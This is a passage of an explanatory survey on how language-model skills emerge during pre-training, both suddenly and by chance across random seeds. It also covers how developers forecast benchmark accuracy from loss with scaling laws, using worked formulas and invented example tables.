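Qin and colleagues tested whether the source of extra tokens matters by training models of 14 to 600 million parameters on new, repeated and paraphrased text. Plotted against validation loss, average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve for all three kinds of text. On harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, where models this small score near chance, the researchers measured loss on the correct answers instead and again found a single curve. The averages could hide differences on individual tasks. *Demystifying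 Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that lower loss went with higher average accuracy in models with 150 million parameters, but the rankings by loss and by accuracy didn't match exactly, and results on single benchmarks were noisy.

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest exception. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag followed the training loss. On GSM8K, models with the same loss scored higher if they used more experts per token. Adding experts without using more of them per token kept lowering the training loss, but beyond some point GSM8K scores got worse. Neither reinforcement learning nor a majority vote over 128 answers removed the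 pattern.

That experiment varied the model's design, not the number of tokens, so it doesn't contradict Du and colleagues' result for dense models, but it does show that the result may not hold for mixture-of-experts models. Du and colleagues found a threshold on GSM8K, among other benchmarks, so the loss at which a model begins to solve GSM8K problems may depend on how many parameters process each token.

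Standard benchmarks can miss other differences between designs. Allen-Zhu trained transformers and several kinds of linear model, which carry information forward in a memory of fixed size. Some of the linear models matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks but could not reliably find a birth year in 500 tokens of background text. The nine benchmarks that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used consist mostly of short questions, so they would not have revealed this weakness.

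Pre-training loss is also a weaker guide to a model's capability after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that differed only in weight decay. The version with the weakest weight decay had the lowest pre-training loss, 2.609, but the other two, with losses of 2.621 and 2.706, did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested one possible explanation, differences in sharpness, on fine-tuned models with matched losses. It found that sharpness didn't reliably predict which model would perform better. Du and colleagues tested their models only by prompting, so their result doesn't cover fine-tuned models.

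## Skills that appear suddenly within a training run, and the part played by chance

Du and colleagues tracked the average loss on all text and the average score on whole benchmarks, and both averages could hide a sudden change in one narrow skill. Such a change is easier to see within a single training run, using a test that depends on that skill alone. On tests like this, some skills go from nearly absent to reliable between neighbouring checkpoints. When a skill appears, and sometimes whether it appears at all, depends on the random seed.

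### Fifty runs, one prompt at a time

Much of the evidence concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. For each token, a head calculates how much information to take from every earlier token, and these weights form its attention pattern. Each layer has several heads, which can specialise. For example, one may take information mainly from the previous token and another from an earlier copy of the same word.

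*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and four co-authors, tracks individual skills through 50 training runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each test was one short prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, so the answer is 9. Another prompt contains the word "attention", which the tokenizer splits in two, and ends with "atten", so the answer is "tion". The pattern-completion test asks for the next entry in a numbered list. In the indirect-object test, a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something away, so the model should name Mary as the recipient.

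Baherwani and colleagues counted a skill as learned if the right token was the model's most probable choice at the end of training. To find when that first happened, they tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half had to contain the change, and so on. This takes about 8 tests instead of 154. It works only if a model keeps a skill once it has learned it, and they checked that assumption.

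All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to copy, as did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did, although runs of the same size differed only in their random seed. Among the successful runs of one size, the skill appeared at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The probability of the right token stayed very low until the checkpoint where the skill appeared, then rose sharply. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have created the jump. Pythia's later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so most of the rise took less than 1% of the run. The rise may have been gradual within that interval, or it may have happened much faster.

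The ten seeds also help test whether a falling learning rate triggered the skill. All runs of one size follow the same learning-rate schedule, so if it had, the skill should have appeared at about the same step in each run.

These results come from single prompts. When the researchers tried several copying prompts on the same model, it began to answer each one correctly at a different point in training. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would average over many such jumps, so its score could rise gradually. This may be why van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy in the same Pythia runs was mostly consistent across seeds.

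### Copying later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the models had suddenly learned where to look in the prompt. They tested this by transferring attention patterns from one checkpoint to another:

1. They took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it.
2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
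3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but gave one head its later pattern. Everything else in the earlier checkpoint stayed the same.
4. They measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer.
5. They repeated this for every head, ranked the heads by their effect, and then replaced the patterns of up to 16 top heads at once.

A head's output is S × V, where S holds the weights in its attention pattern and V holds the information available from each token. The transfer replaces S with the later pattern S′ and keeps the earlier V, so the head outputs S′ × V.

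When enough heads were replaced, the earlier checkpoint gave the right answer most of the probability that the later checkpoint gave it. Replacing fewer heads had a smaller effect, so the skill depended on several heads together. In the copying test, two important heads spread their attention weight almost evenly over the prompt before the change. Afterward, one took information from the previous token and the other from the token to be copied. In the indirect-object test, a head that had put much of its attention weight on "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

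The experiment suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already turn the right information into the right answer, but mainly lacked a way to find that information. However, a later pattern also marks where the answer is in that particular prompt, and the researchers chose the 16 heads because they helped with the same prompt. Comparing prompts provides evidence that the heads serve a more general skill. In the 410-million-parameter models, an average of 23% of the important heads that either of two copying prompts used were shared by both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. For one seed, the overlap was 7%, barely above chance.

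An artificial task helps explain why a pattern might be learned all at once. A small transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. An attention head that has found only two of the three bits doesn't reduce the loss, because the third can still flip the answer. During training, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped in steps, each time the model learned the rule for one output bit. The order of the steps varied with the random seed.

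When the researchers pushed the heads towards the correct pattern, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In another artificial task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows lengthened the initial flat stretch, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the heads pushed towards the right cells, the flat stretch lasted only about 100 steps. Partial solutions probably help more often with ordinary text, so these experiments show how a sudden gain can arise but not how common such gains are in language.

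The number of tokens a model needs to learn a skill also depends on what it has trained on. The researchers trained 160-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text, some of them after a short phase on artificial sequences. The models given that phase learned "attention"-style repetition earlier, even counting the extra tokens, but showed no consistent benefit for pattern completion. None of the models learned to copy within the 10 billion tokens. The benefit is uncertain because there were only four seeds and the timing varied so much.

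### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported a sudden change in attention heads during training. The paper studied a pair of heads that continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair makes B more likely. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token. The second, called an induction head, uses this information to find the token that came after the earlier A.

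"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how much 34 transformers gain from earlier text by comparing each model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Before about 2.5 billion training tokens, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. After about 5 billion, it was roughly 0.4 nats lower, and the difference stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period.

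For the larger models, this period was perhaps 1 to 2% of the run, but the token count doubled during it. Over 75% of the final gain came within that doubling, so the rise still counts as a jump when measured once per doubling.

Unlike most sudden gains, this one shows up in the average loss, as a short stretch of steeper improvement. Repetition is common in text, so the skill affects a large share of tokens. The researchers used the opening of a Harry Potter book as an example. After the change, their model was better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

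Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the learning rate, warm-up or weight decay that would explain the timing. They also had experimental evidence that the heads were responsible. One-layer models, which cannot form the usual pair of heads, never showed the rise. When the researchers altered the network so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models showed the rise and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the gain from earlier text. The researchers did not repeat this test on their full-scale models, which they measured only about 15 times per run, and they describe the evidence from those models as correlational.

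Later experiments on small networks also link induction heads to sudden drops in loss. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a labelling task in which the network at first guessed between the two labels in the prompt. Its loss then fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer's training to 19 numbers. Only three grew large, and together they formed an induction head. Training those three alone produced a similar but slightly earlier drop in loss.

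### Grammar in BERT

BERT, an older kind of language model, predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained BERT with three random seeds and found that these heads formed within a brief period. Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can pick the grammatical one of two nearly identical sentences, began to rise soon afterwards.

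The average loss also fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Each step processed 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so the drop came between about 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens. This is close to the induction-head period, although the models, text and training objectives differ.

To date each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the point t where a measure f speeds up the most:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

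The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ. Almost any curve has a point where this difference is largest, so the formula can be used to locate a sudden change in time but not to prove that one happened. The curves themselves are better evidence, because they rose abruptly at a consistent time in all three runs and the changes remained under continuous measures.

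The researchers then tested whether grammar depended on these heads by adding a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. When they applied this penalty throughout training, the heads did not form and the rise on BLiMP did not happen. Encouraging the heads from the start improved the model early on but made it worse later. Suppressing them for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model after 100,000 steps, though the advantage faded with longer training. In this case, the sudden gain came from one useful strategy among several that compete during training.

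The timing varied much less here than for copying in Pythia. This may be because grammar and repetition matter in almost every passage, so every run includes many examples of them early on. Consistent with this, even small Pythia models learned the "attention"-style repetition test rather early.

### How many sudden gains can produce a smooth loss

A model could learn skills in sudden steps while its average loss falls smoothly, provided that the steps come at different times and most are small. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory of scaling laws on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, that each skill is either learned or not, and that models learn them in order of how often they are useful.

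Let the k-th most common skill matter on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it matters, then after n skills the loss still to be removed is proportional to

k = n+1, n+2, … : Σ k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

Suppose a skill also takes longer to learn in proportion to its rarity. The n-th skill then arrives after a number of tokens proportional to n^(α+1), so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)). Putting this into the expression for the remaining loss gives

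remaining loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

This is a power law like the data term in the Chinchilla formula, although every individual skill arrives in a single step.

In an invented example with α = 0.5, the most common skill matters on 10% of tokens, and the model learns it after 1 billion training tokens. Skill k matters on 10%/k^1.5 of tokens, and the model learns it after k^1.5 billion. Each skill lowers the loss by 2 on the tokens that need it. The remaining loss falls roughly as D^(−1/3), an exponent between the 0.28 and 0.37 of the two Chinchilla fits.

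| Training tokens (billions) | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned so far | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Loss still to be removed | 0.322 | 0.188 | 0.098 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Drop in average loss from the latest skill | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |

The first few steps would be visible on a loss curve, much as the induction-head bump is. Between 512 and 4,096 billion tokens, the model learns another 192 skills, but the average loss falls by only 0.025, or about 0.00013 per skill, so this stretch would look smooth on any normal plot. Yet the model would fail a test that depended only on skill 200 until about 2,800 billion tokens, and then start passing it.

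Michaud and colleagues reproduced the effect with 500 artificial subtasks. In each, the model had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks appeared in training much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss across subtasks followed a smooth power law.

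"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but for most it fell at several. The paper explains this by proposing that most tokens depend on several skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory that models learn skills in discrete steps hard to disprove, because enough small steps can add up to any gradual curve. The comparisons also varied model size, not the number of training tokens.

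The theory makes one prediction that can be checked against the Chinchilla fits. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model-size exponent of α implies a data exponent of α/(α+1). The published size exponent of 0.34 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.25, and the published value is 0.28. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the prediction is 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37, which is a poor match. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a variant, the Domino model, which predicts equal exponents for size and steps. This is closer to the corrected fit, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, although the variant also fails in some cases. The general idea that sudden gains in individual skills can average out to a smooth curve does not depend on either set of exponents.

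The same idea implies that the number of distinct tokens matters as well as the total. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for repeated text, assuming that further passes over a corpus do not supply rare skills that are missing from it.

### Searching for steps that the loss conceals

In the invented example, someone who knew which tokens depended on skill 200 could plot the loss on those tokens separately and see the step. For real text, nobody has a list of which tokens depend on which skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such groups of tokens automatically. It splits each change in loss according to the directions in which training moved the parameters, then groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways.

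Kangaslahti and colleagues applied the method to artificial arithmetic and English text, and found groups that match recognisable skills, each with its own sudden improvements. They conclude that such breakthroughs happen often during training, although the loss curve is mostly smooth. Because the method searches for shared changes in loss, these results don't show what proportion of a model's learning happens suddenly.

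*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a similar claim with much weaker evidence. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Partway through training, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curves showed no break at that point.

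The two researchers treat their measures as continuous and therefore free of the scoring problem. However, the model normally wrote its samples by always choosing the most probable character, so a small change in probability can change a whole word. This brings back the kind of threshold they wanted to avoid. The fastest growth in correct vocabulary also took about 150 of the run's 600 steps, so at least this part of the change was not very sudden.

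### Hundreds of seeds on an addition task

Ten seeds are enough to show that timing varies, but too few to measure how the odds of success change. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition, with 200 seeds for each model size. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test, so the models had to generalise to longer numbers. Transformers can do this if they write the digits in reverse order and receive hints about their positions, as these models did.

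At many sizes, the scores formed two groups, one low and one high, with few runs in between. As models grew, the most common score jumped from the low group to the high one, while the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% changed more gradually. A researcher with one run per size would usually see the jump and miss the gradual change in the odds of a high score.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. A successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 0%. Each study trains one model of each size.

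| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (%) | 5 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Average score over many seeds (%) | 4.5 | 18 | 45 | 72 | 85.5 |
| Scores in study A (%) | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Scores in study B (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Scores in study C (%) | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Studies A and B each show a clean jump, but at different model sizes. In Study C, the skill appears, disappears and reappears. With these odds, 72% of such studies would show exactly one clean jump, and 27% would show at least one drop. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't remove this variation, because the starting values it produces for one size have no meaningful relation to those for another.

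Training tokens differ slightly because checkpoints from one run are not independent. Suppose ten runs learn a skill at different points, the first after 20 billion tokens, the second after 40 billion, and so on up to 200 billion. Each run's score stays flat, jumps once and then stays high, but the average over the ten runs rises by a tenth of its range every 20 billion tokens. Both curves are accurate. The average shows the chance that a run has learned the skill by a given token count, but a developer who trains one large model would see a single jump.

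In the addition experiment, one-layer and two-layer models almost never succeeded, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score rose only at larger sizes, so the size at which a typical run succeeds can be well above the smallest size at which any run does. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a model of that size can't learn a skill.

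In a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, the average score fell as models became wider, then rose again. The scores of successful runs improved steadily with width, and the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

### Why a continuous measure did not remove the split

The addition scores used exact match, so the scoring rule could have produced the two groups. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over all the test problems, and the runs still formed two groups. This measure detects the same failures as exact match, because one badly predicted token is enough to make a sum wrong, but it has no threshold.

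A continuous score removes a split between runs only if their underlying probabilities are close together. Here, the lowest probability that a model assigned to any correct token was very different in successful and failed runs, so the continuous score still separated the two groups.

### Retraining Qwen on different amounts of MMLU text

Training hundreds of real language models from scratch would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones and retrained them. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the final output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model on mixes of news text and MMLU practice questions. The main experiment used 80 different sets of random values for each mix.

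For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mix:

| Share of MMLU text | MMLU scores across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most models near 0% |
| 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All 80 models around or above 25% |

A score near 0%, far below chance, means the model was not giving valid answers. The split at 10% therefore mostly separates models that had relearned the multiple-choice format from models that had not. Only the models clearly above 25% had also recovered some of the knowledge that MMLU tests. This fits the earlier evidence that answering with a letter is a separate skill, and it also means the split provides little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge.

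The split remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test showed that the models were very unlikely to form a single group (p < 0.001). In the 5% mix, this loss also showed groups among the weak models that were not visible in accuracy. The ordinary training loss of the same 80 models, however, formed one smooth peak, so it would not have revealed the split on its own.

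The larger Qwen model needed less relevant text. With 10% MMLU text, its scores were all around the level of random guessing or better, while the smaller model's scores split into two groups. Larger Pythia models were also more reliable at copying. For a given skill, chance therefore seems to matter most in models that are only just large enough or have only just been trained on enough relevant text. Results could be just as uncertain for a much larger model learning a harder skill, but these experiments didn't test that.

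A separate grammar experiment showed that a model's odds of learning a skill can change quickly as its training data changes. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial English sentences and tested whether they turned statements into questions by following sentence structure or by moving the first auxiliary verb. Average accuracy rose from near 0% to about 80% once sentences with nested clauses made up 10% of those the models practised copying. Even then, models trained from some random seeds learned the wrong rule. Using more seeds would have given a better estimate of average accuracy at each data mix, but it would not have made the rise gradual.

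None of these experiments varied the total number of training tokens in full pre-training runs. The addition study changed model size, and the Qwen study changed the share of relevant text in a short retraining period. The retrained models kept most of their original parameters, so they began with far more in common than models trained from scratch. According to the appendix, the mixes for the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 20 seeds each instead of 80, which makes its results less certain.

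The Pythia runs are full pre-training runs, but the largest models have only 410 million parameters and the tests measure very simple skills. Repeating the 80-seed design with models like LLaMA-7B, each trained on 1 trillion tokens, would take about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times the compute used for LLaMA-65B.

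## Predicting benchmark gains before training

Training dozens of large models with different seeds costs too much, so developers have to extrapolate from smaller runs to predict the gain from additional tokens. Whether that extrapolation is accurate is a separate question from whether the gain is smooth.

A smooth gain can still come as a surprise. MMLU scores climb gradually at lower losses, but the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained gave no sign of this because none reached the loss at which the climb begins.

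A late, steep rise can be predictable. In the earlier exact-match example, it is hard to predict the next score from the 0.7% and 7% reached after 10 and 100 billion training tokens. But the loss per answer token follows a power law, and extrapolating it to 1 trillion tokens correctly predicts a score of 25%. Even an abrupt change is predictable if it happens at the same point in every run, as with BERT's grammar heads, but not if its timing varies with the seed, as with copying in Pythia.

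### Forecasting in two steps

Most forecasts go through the loss, because it is easier to extrapolate than accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use two formulas. The first predicts the task loss, L, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to one benchmark. It has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, but the researchers fit the constants separately for each benchmark. The second formula converts the task loss into accuracy along an S-shaped curve:

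accuracy = c + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score of a very weak model, usually close to chance, and a is the most a model can gain above c. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is.

The team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, fitted both formulas to a "ladder" of small models that took about 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict. One of those two had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. Both used far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for both models came within 2 points of the real scores. The forecasts were worse on other benchmarks, often those where scores fluctuated more.

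Meta used a similar method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a first step that predicts task loss from compute, without separate terms for parameters and tokens. This works because Meta used only models with the best split between parameters and tokens for their compute budget, so compute determines both numbers. The forecast doesn't apply to an over-trained model such as Llama 3 8B.

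For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute than the small ones and so covered more of the S-curve. The small models had used up to 10²² operations, and the 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta calls the forecast quite accurate and says it only slightly underestimated the final score, but gives no error figure and shows the result for only one benchmark, the harder half of ARC.

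### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer has fitted this formula to the task loss on an invented four-option benchmark, with N and D in billions:

L = 0.6 + 0.3/N^0.3 + 1.2/D^0.3

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.167 and the data term is 0.100, so the predicted task loss is 0.867. If the second step gives c = 25%, a = 70%, k = 6 and L₀ = 0.95, the predicted accuracy is

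25% + 70%/(1 + e^(6 × (0.867 − 0.95))) = 68.5%

Training the same model on 8 trillion tokens would lower the loss to 0.848 and raise the score to 70.4%. The developer can therefore estimate the gain from the extra tokens before training on them.

The second step is easy to get wrong. The table compares the S-curve above with one with k = 4 and L₀ = 0.73.

| Parameters | Tokens | Task loss | Accuracy, first curve (%) | Accuracy, second curve (%) |
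|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 4 billion | 1.88 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.39 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 1.14 | 41.6 | 36.2 |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 0.87 | 68.5 | 50.6 |

The two curves give almost the same scores for the first two models. On a 1,000-question test, chance alone moves a score by about 1.4 points, so a developer could not tell from these models which curve is right. Both curves are smooth, yet their forecasts for the large model differ by 18 points. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on ten times as many tokens would distinguish the curves, using less than 1% of the large model's compute.

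### Forecasts for over-trained models

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested how accurate forecasts remain past the Chinchilla ratio. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

They assumed that the Chinchilla exponents α and β are equal. The formula can then be written in terms of compute, C, and tokens per parameter, M:

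L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η), where η = α/2

The exponent on compute, C, is the same for every ratio of tokens to parameters, M. Over-training therefore gives a model a higher loss for the same compute but doesn't change how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows with M held fixed. The measured losses fitted this pattern well, except for models trained on 5 tokens per parameter.

Five models with at most 411 million parameters were enough to forecast the loss of much larger ones. The forecast was off by 0.7% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that used over 300 times the compute of the five small runs combined. It was equally close for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, which is near the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters.

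Benchmarks were harder. Gadre and colleagues predicted the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks, from the loss on general web text:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

To fit this second formula, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which took about 90% of the compute in the fit. That cut the extrapolation to a little over 20 times the compute. The forecast of the over-trained model's average error rate was then off by 3.6%. The next table shows how far off the forecasts were for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, with one row for each training text. The percentages are relative, so if a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a forecast that is off by 5% would be 38% or 42%.

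| Training text | ARC, easier half | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

The 0.05% error was partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the same forecast was off by 10.6%. The loss forecast did not use that model, so all of the added error came from the step that predicts benchmark score from loss.

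The choice of tasks also made gains easier to predict. Of 46 candidates, Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had scored 10 points above chance, so small models could already partly do them. They left out MMLU because the models scored close to chance on it. They report that adding tasks like MMLU doesn't invalidate their results, but an average that includes flat scores doesn't show when those scores will start to rise.

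### Why an average is easier to predict

Errors on different tasks partly cancel out. If forecasts for n tasks each have a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ × √(1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n)

If the predictions for 17 tasks are each typically off by 10 points, the predicted average is typically off by 2.4 points when the errors are independent and by 7.3 points when the correlation between errors is 0.5. Averaging helps because tasks that do better than expected offset tasks that do worse, so it helps little when something moves all the scores the same way, such as a change in the training text.

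The average is therefore useful for choosing between two training recipes, but it is a poor guide for a developer worried about one dangerous skill, for whom an 80% error on a single task matters more than a 0.05% error on the average.

### Probability on the wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines an additional difficulty in predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, who led the critique of emergent abilities, also led this work. The task loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of a few particular wrong answers.

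Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the two answers 4% and 5%. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how much probability each wrong option gains or loses.

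To score a multiple-choice question, the evaluator takes the probability the model gives the right answer, then calculates its share of the total for the listed options, and finally checks whether it is the highest. Schaeffer's team found that the relationship with compute gets weaker at each step, which helps explain why loss is much more predictable than accuracy, even on the same questions.

The finding doesn't rule out two-step forecasts. If the probabilities of wrong options change in a regular way across a whole benchmark, the S-curve accounts for the change, and the Allen Institute's results suggest that this happens on some benchmarks. But forecasters need to check for this regularity each time, because one Mamba model scored at chance on ARC even though its task loss was normal.

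### How often the fits fail

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted all 46 of Gadre and colleagues' candidate tasks by the shape of their scaling curves. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved predictably, meaning that scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose.

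Gadre and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appear in both their collection and another project's. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in their results but followed a clean curve in the other project's, which used more answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in the other project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend was easier to see in Gadre and colleagues' wider range. An irregular curve can therefore reflect how researchers ran the test as well as how the models learn.

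Lourie and colleagues got the 39% figure by classifying the shapes of curves, and didn't measure how far any forecast missed. A task that stays flat and then rises counts as irregular, although an S-curve may fit it well once the rise has begun. The models were also small, so some results may be flat only because the test was too hard for them. The researchers limit the claim to current practice and expect that better methods could improve the figure. The figure is still good evidence against assuming that a new benchmark will follow a simple curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the wider literature, similarly finds that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it.

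In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2026) report better forecasts from fitting accuracy directly to training compute, instead of predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss. This avoids compounding the errors of the two steps. They tested the method on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training budget of those used in the fit. The method needs models that already score above chance, so it doesn't help predict abilities that have yet to appear.

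In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of public model checkpoints to learn how scores tend to continue, instead of choosing a formula. The team includes Hu, Lourie and Cho, who had counted the failures. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. It also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen. Even the S-curves did fairly well by this measure, which is hard to reconcile with a pessimistic reading of the 39% figure. However, an average over 66 tasks can hide large errors on the few that rise abruptly.

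### Forecasting from below chance

Gains are hardest to predict on a benchmark where every available model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, observed that a model that can't do a task when prompted may manage it after fine-tuning on examples. Fine-tuning allows weaker models to score above chance, and using more examples extends this to even weaker ones.

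Developers can fine-tune models on progressively fewer examples to estimate the pre-training loss at which a prompted model will start to score above chance. In a hypothetical case, models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples start to score above chance at a loss of 2.60, those fine-tuned on 1,000 at 2.45, and those fine-tuned on 100 at 2.30. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.15, so with only the 10 examples that fit in a prompt, models should start to score above chance at about 2.15. A developer can then use a scaling law for the loss to estimate how many training tokens a model would need to reach that loss.

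Snell and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks where larger open models already scored above chance, so they could check its predictions. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the compute would score above chance. At the Chinchilla ratio, four times the compute means about twice the parameters and twice the tokens, so the method can help plan the next model but not models beyond that.

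van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reach much further by making the test easier instead of training on it. They give the model part of a worked solution, either its first few lines or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token. They then fit one formula to all the scores:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l)/(1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

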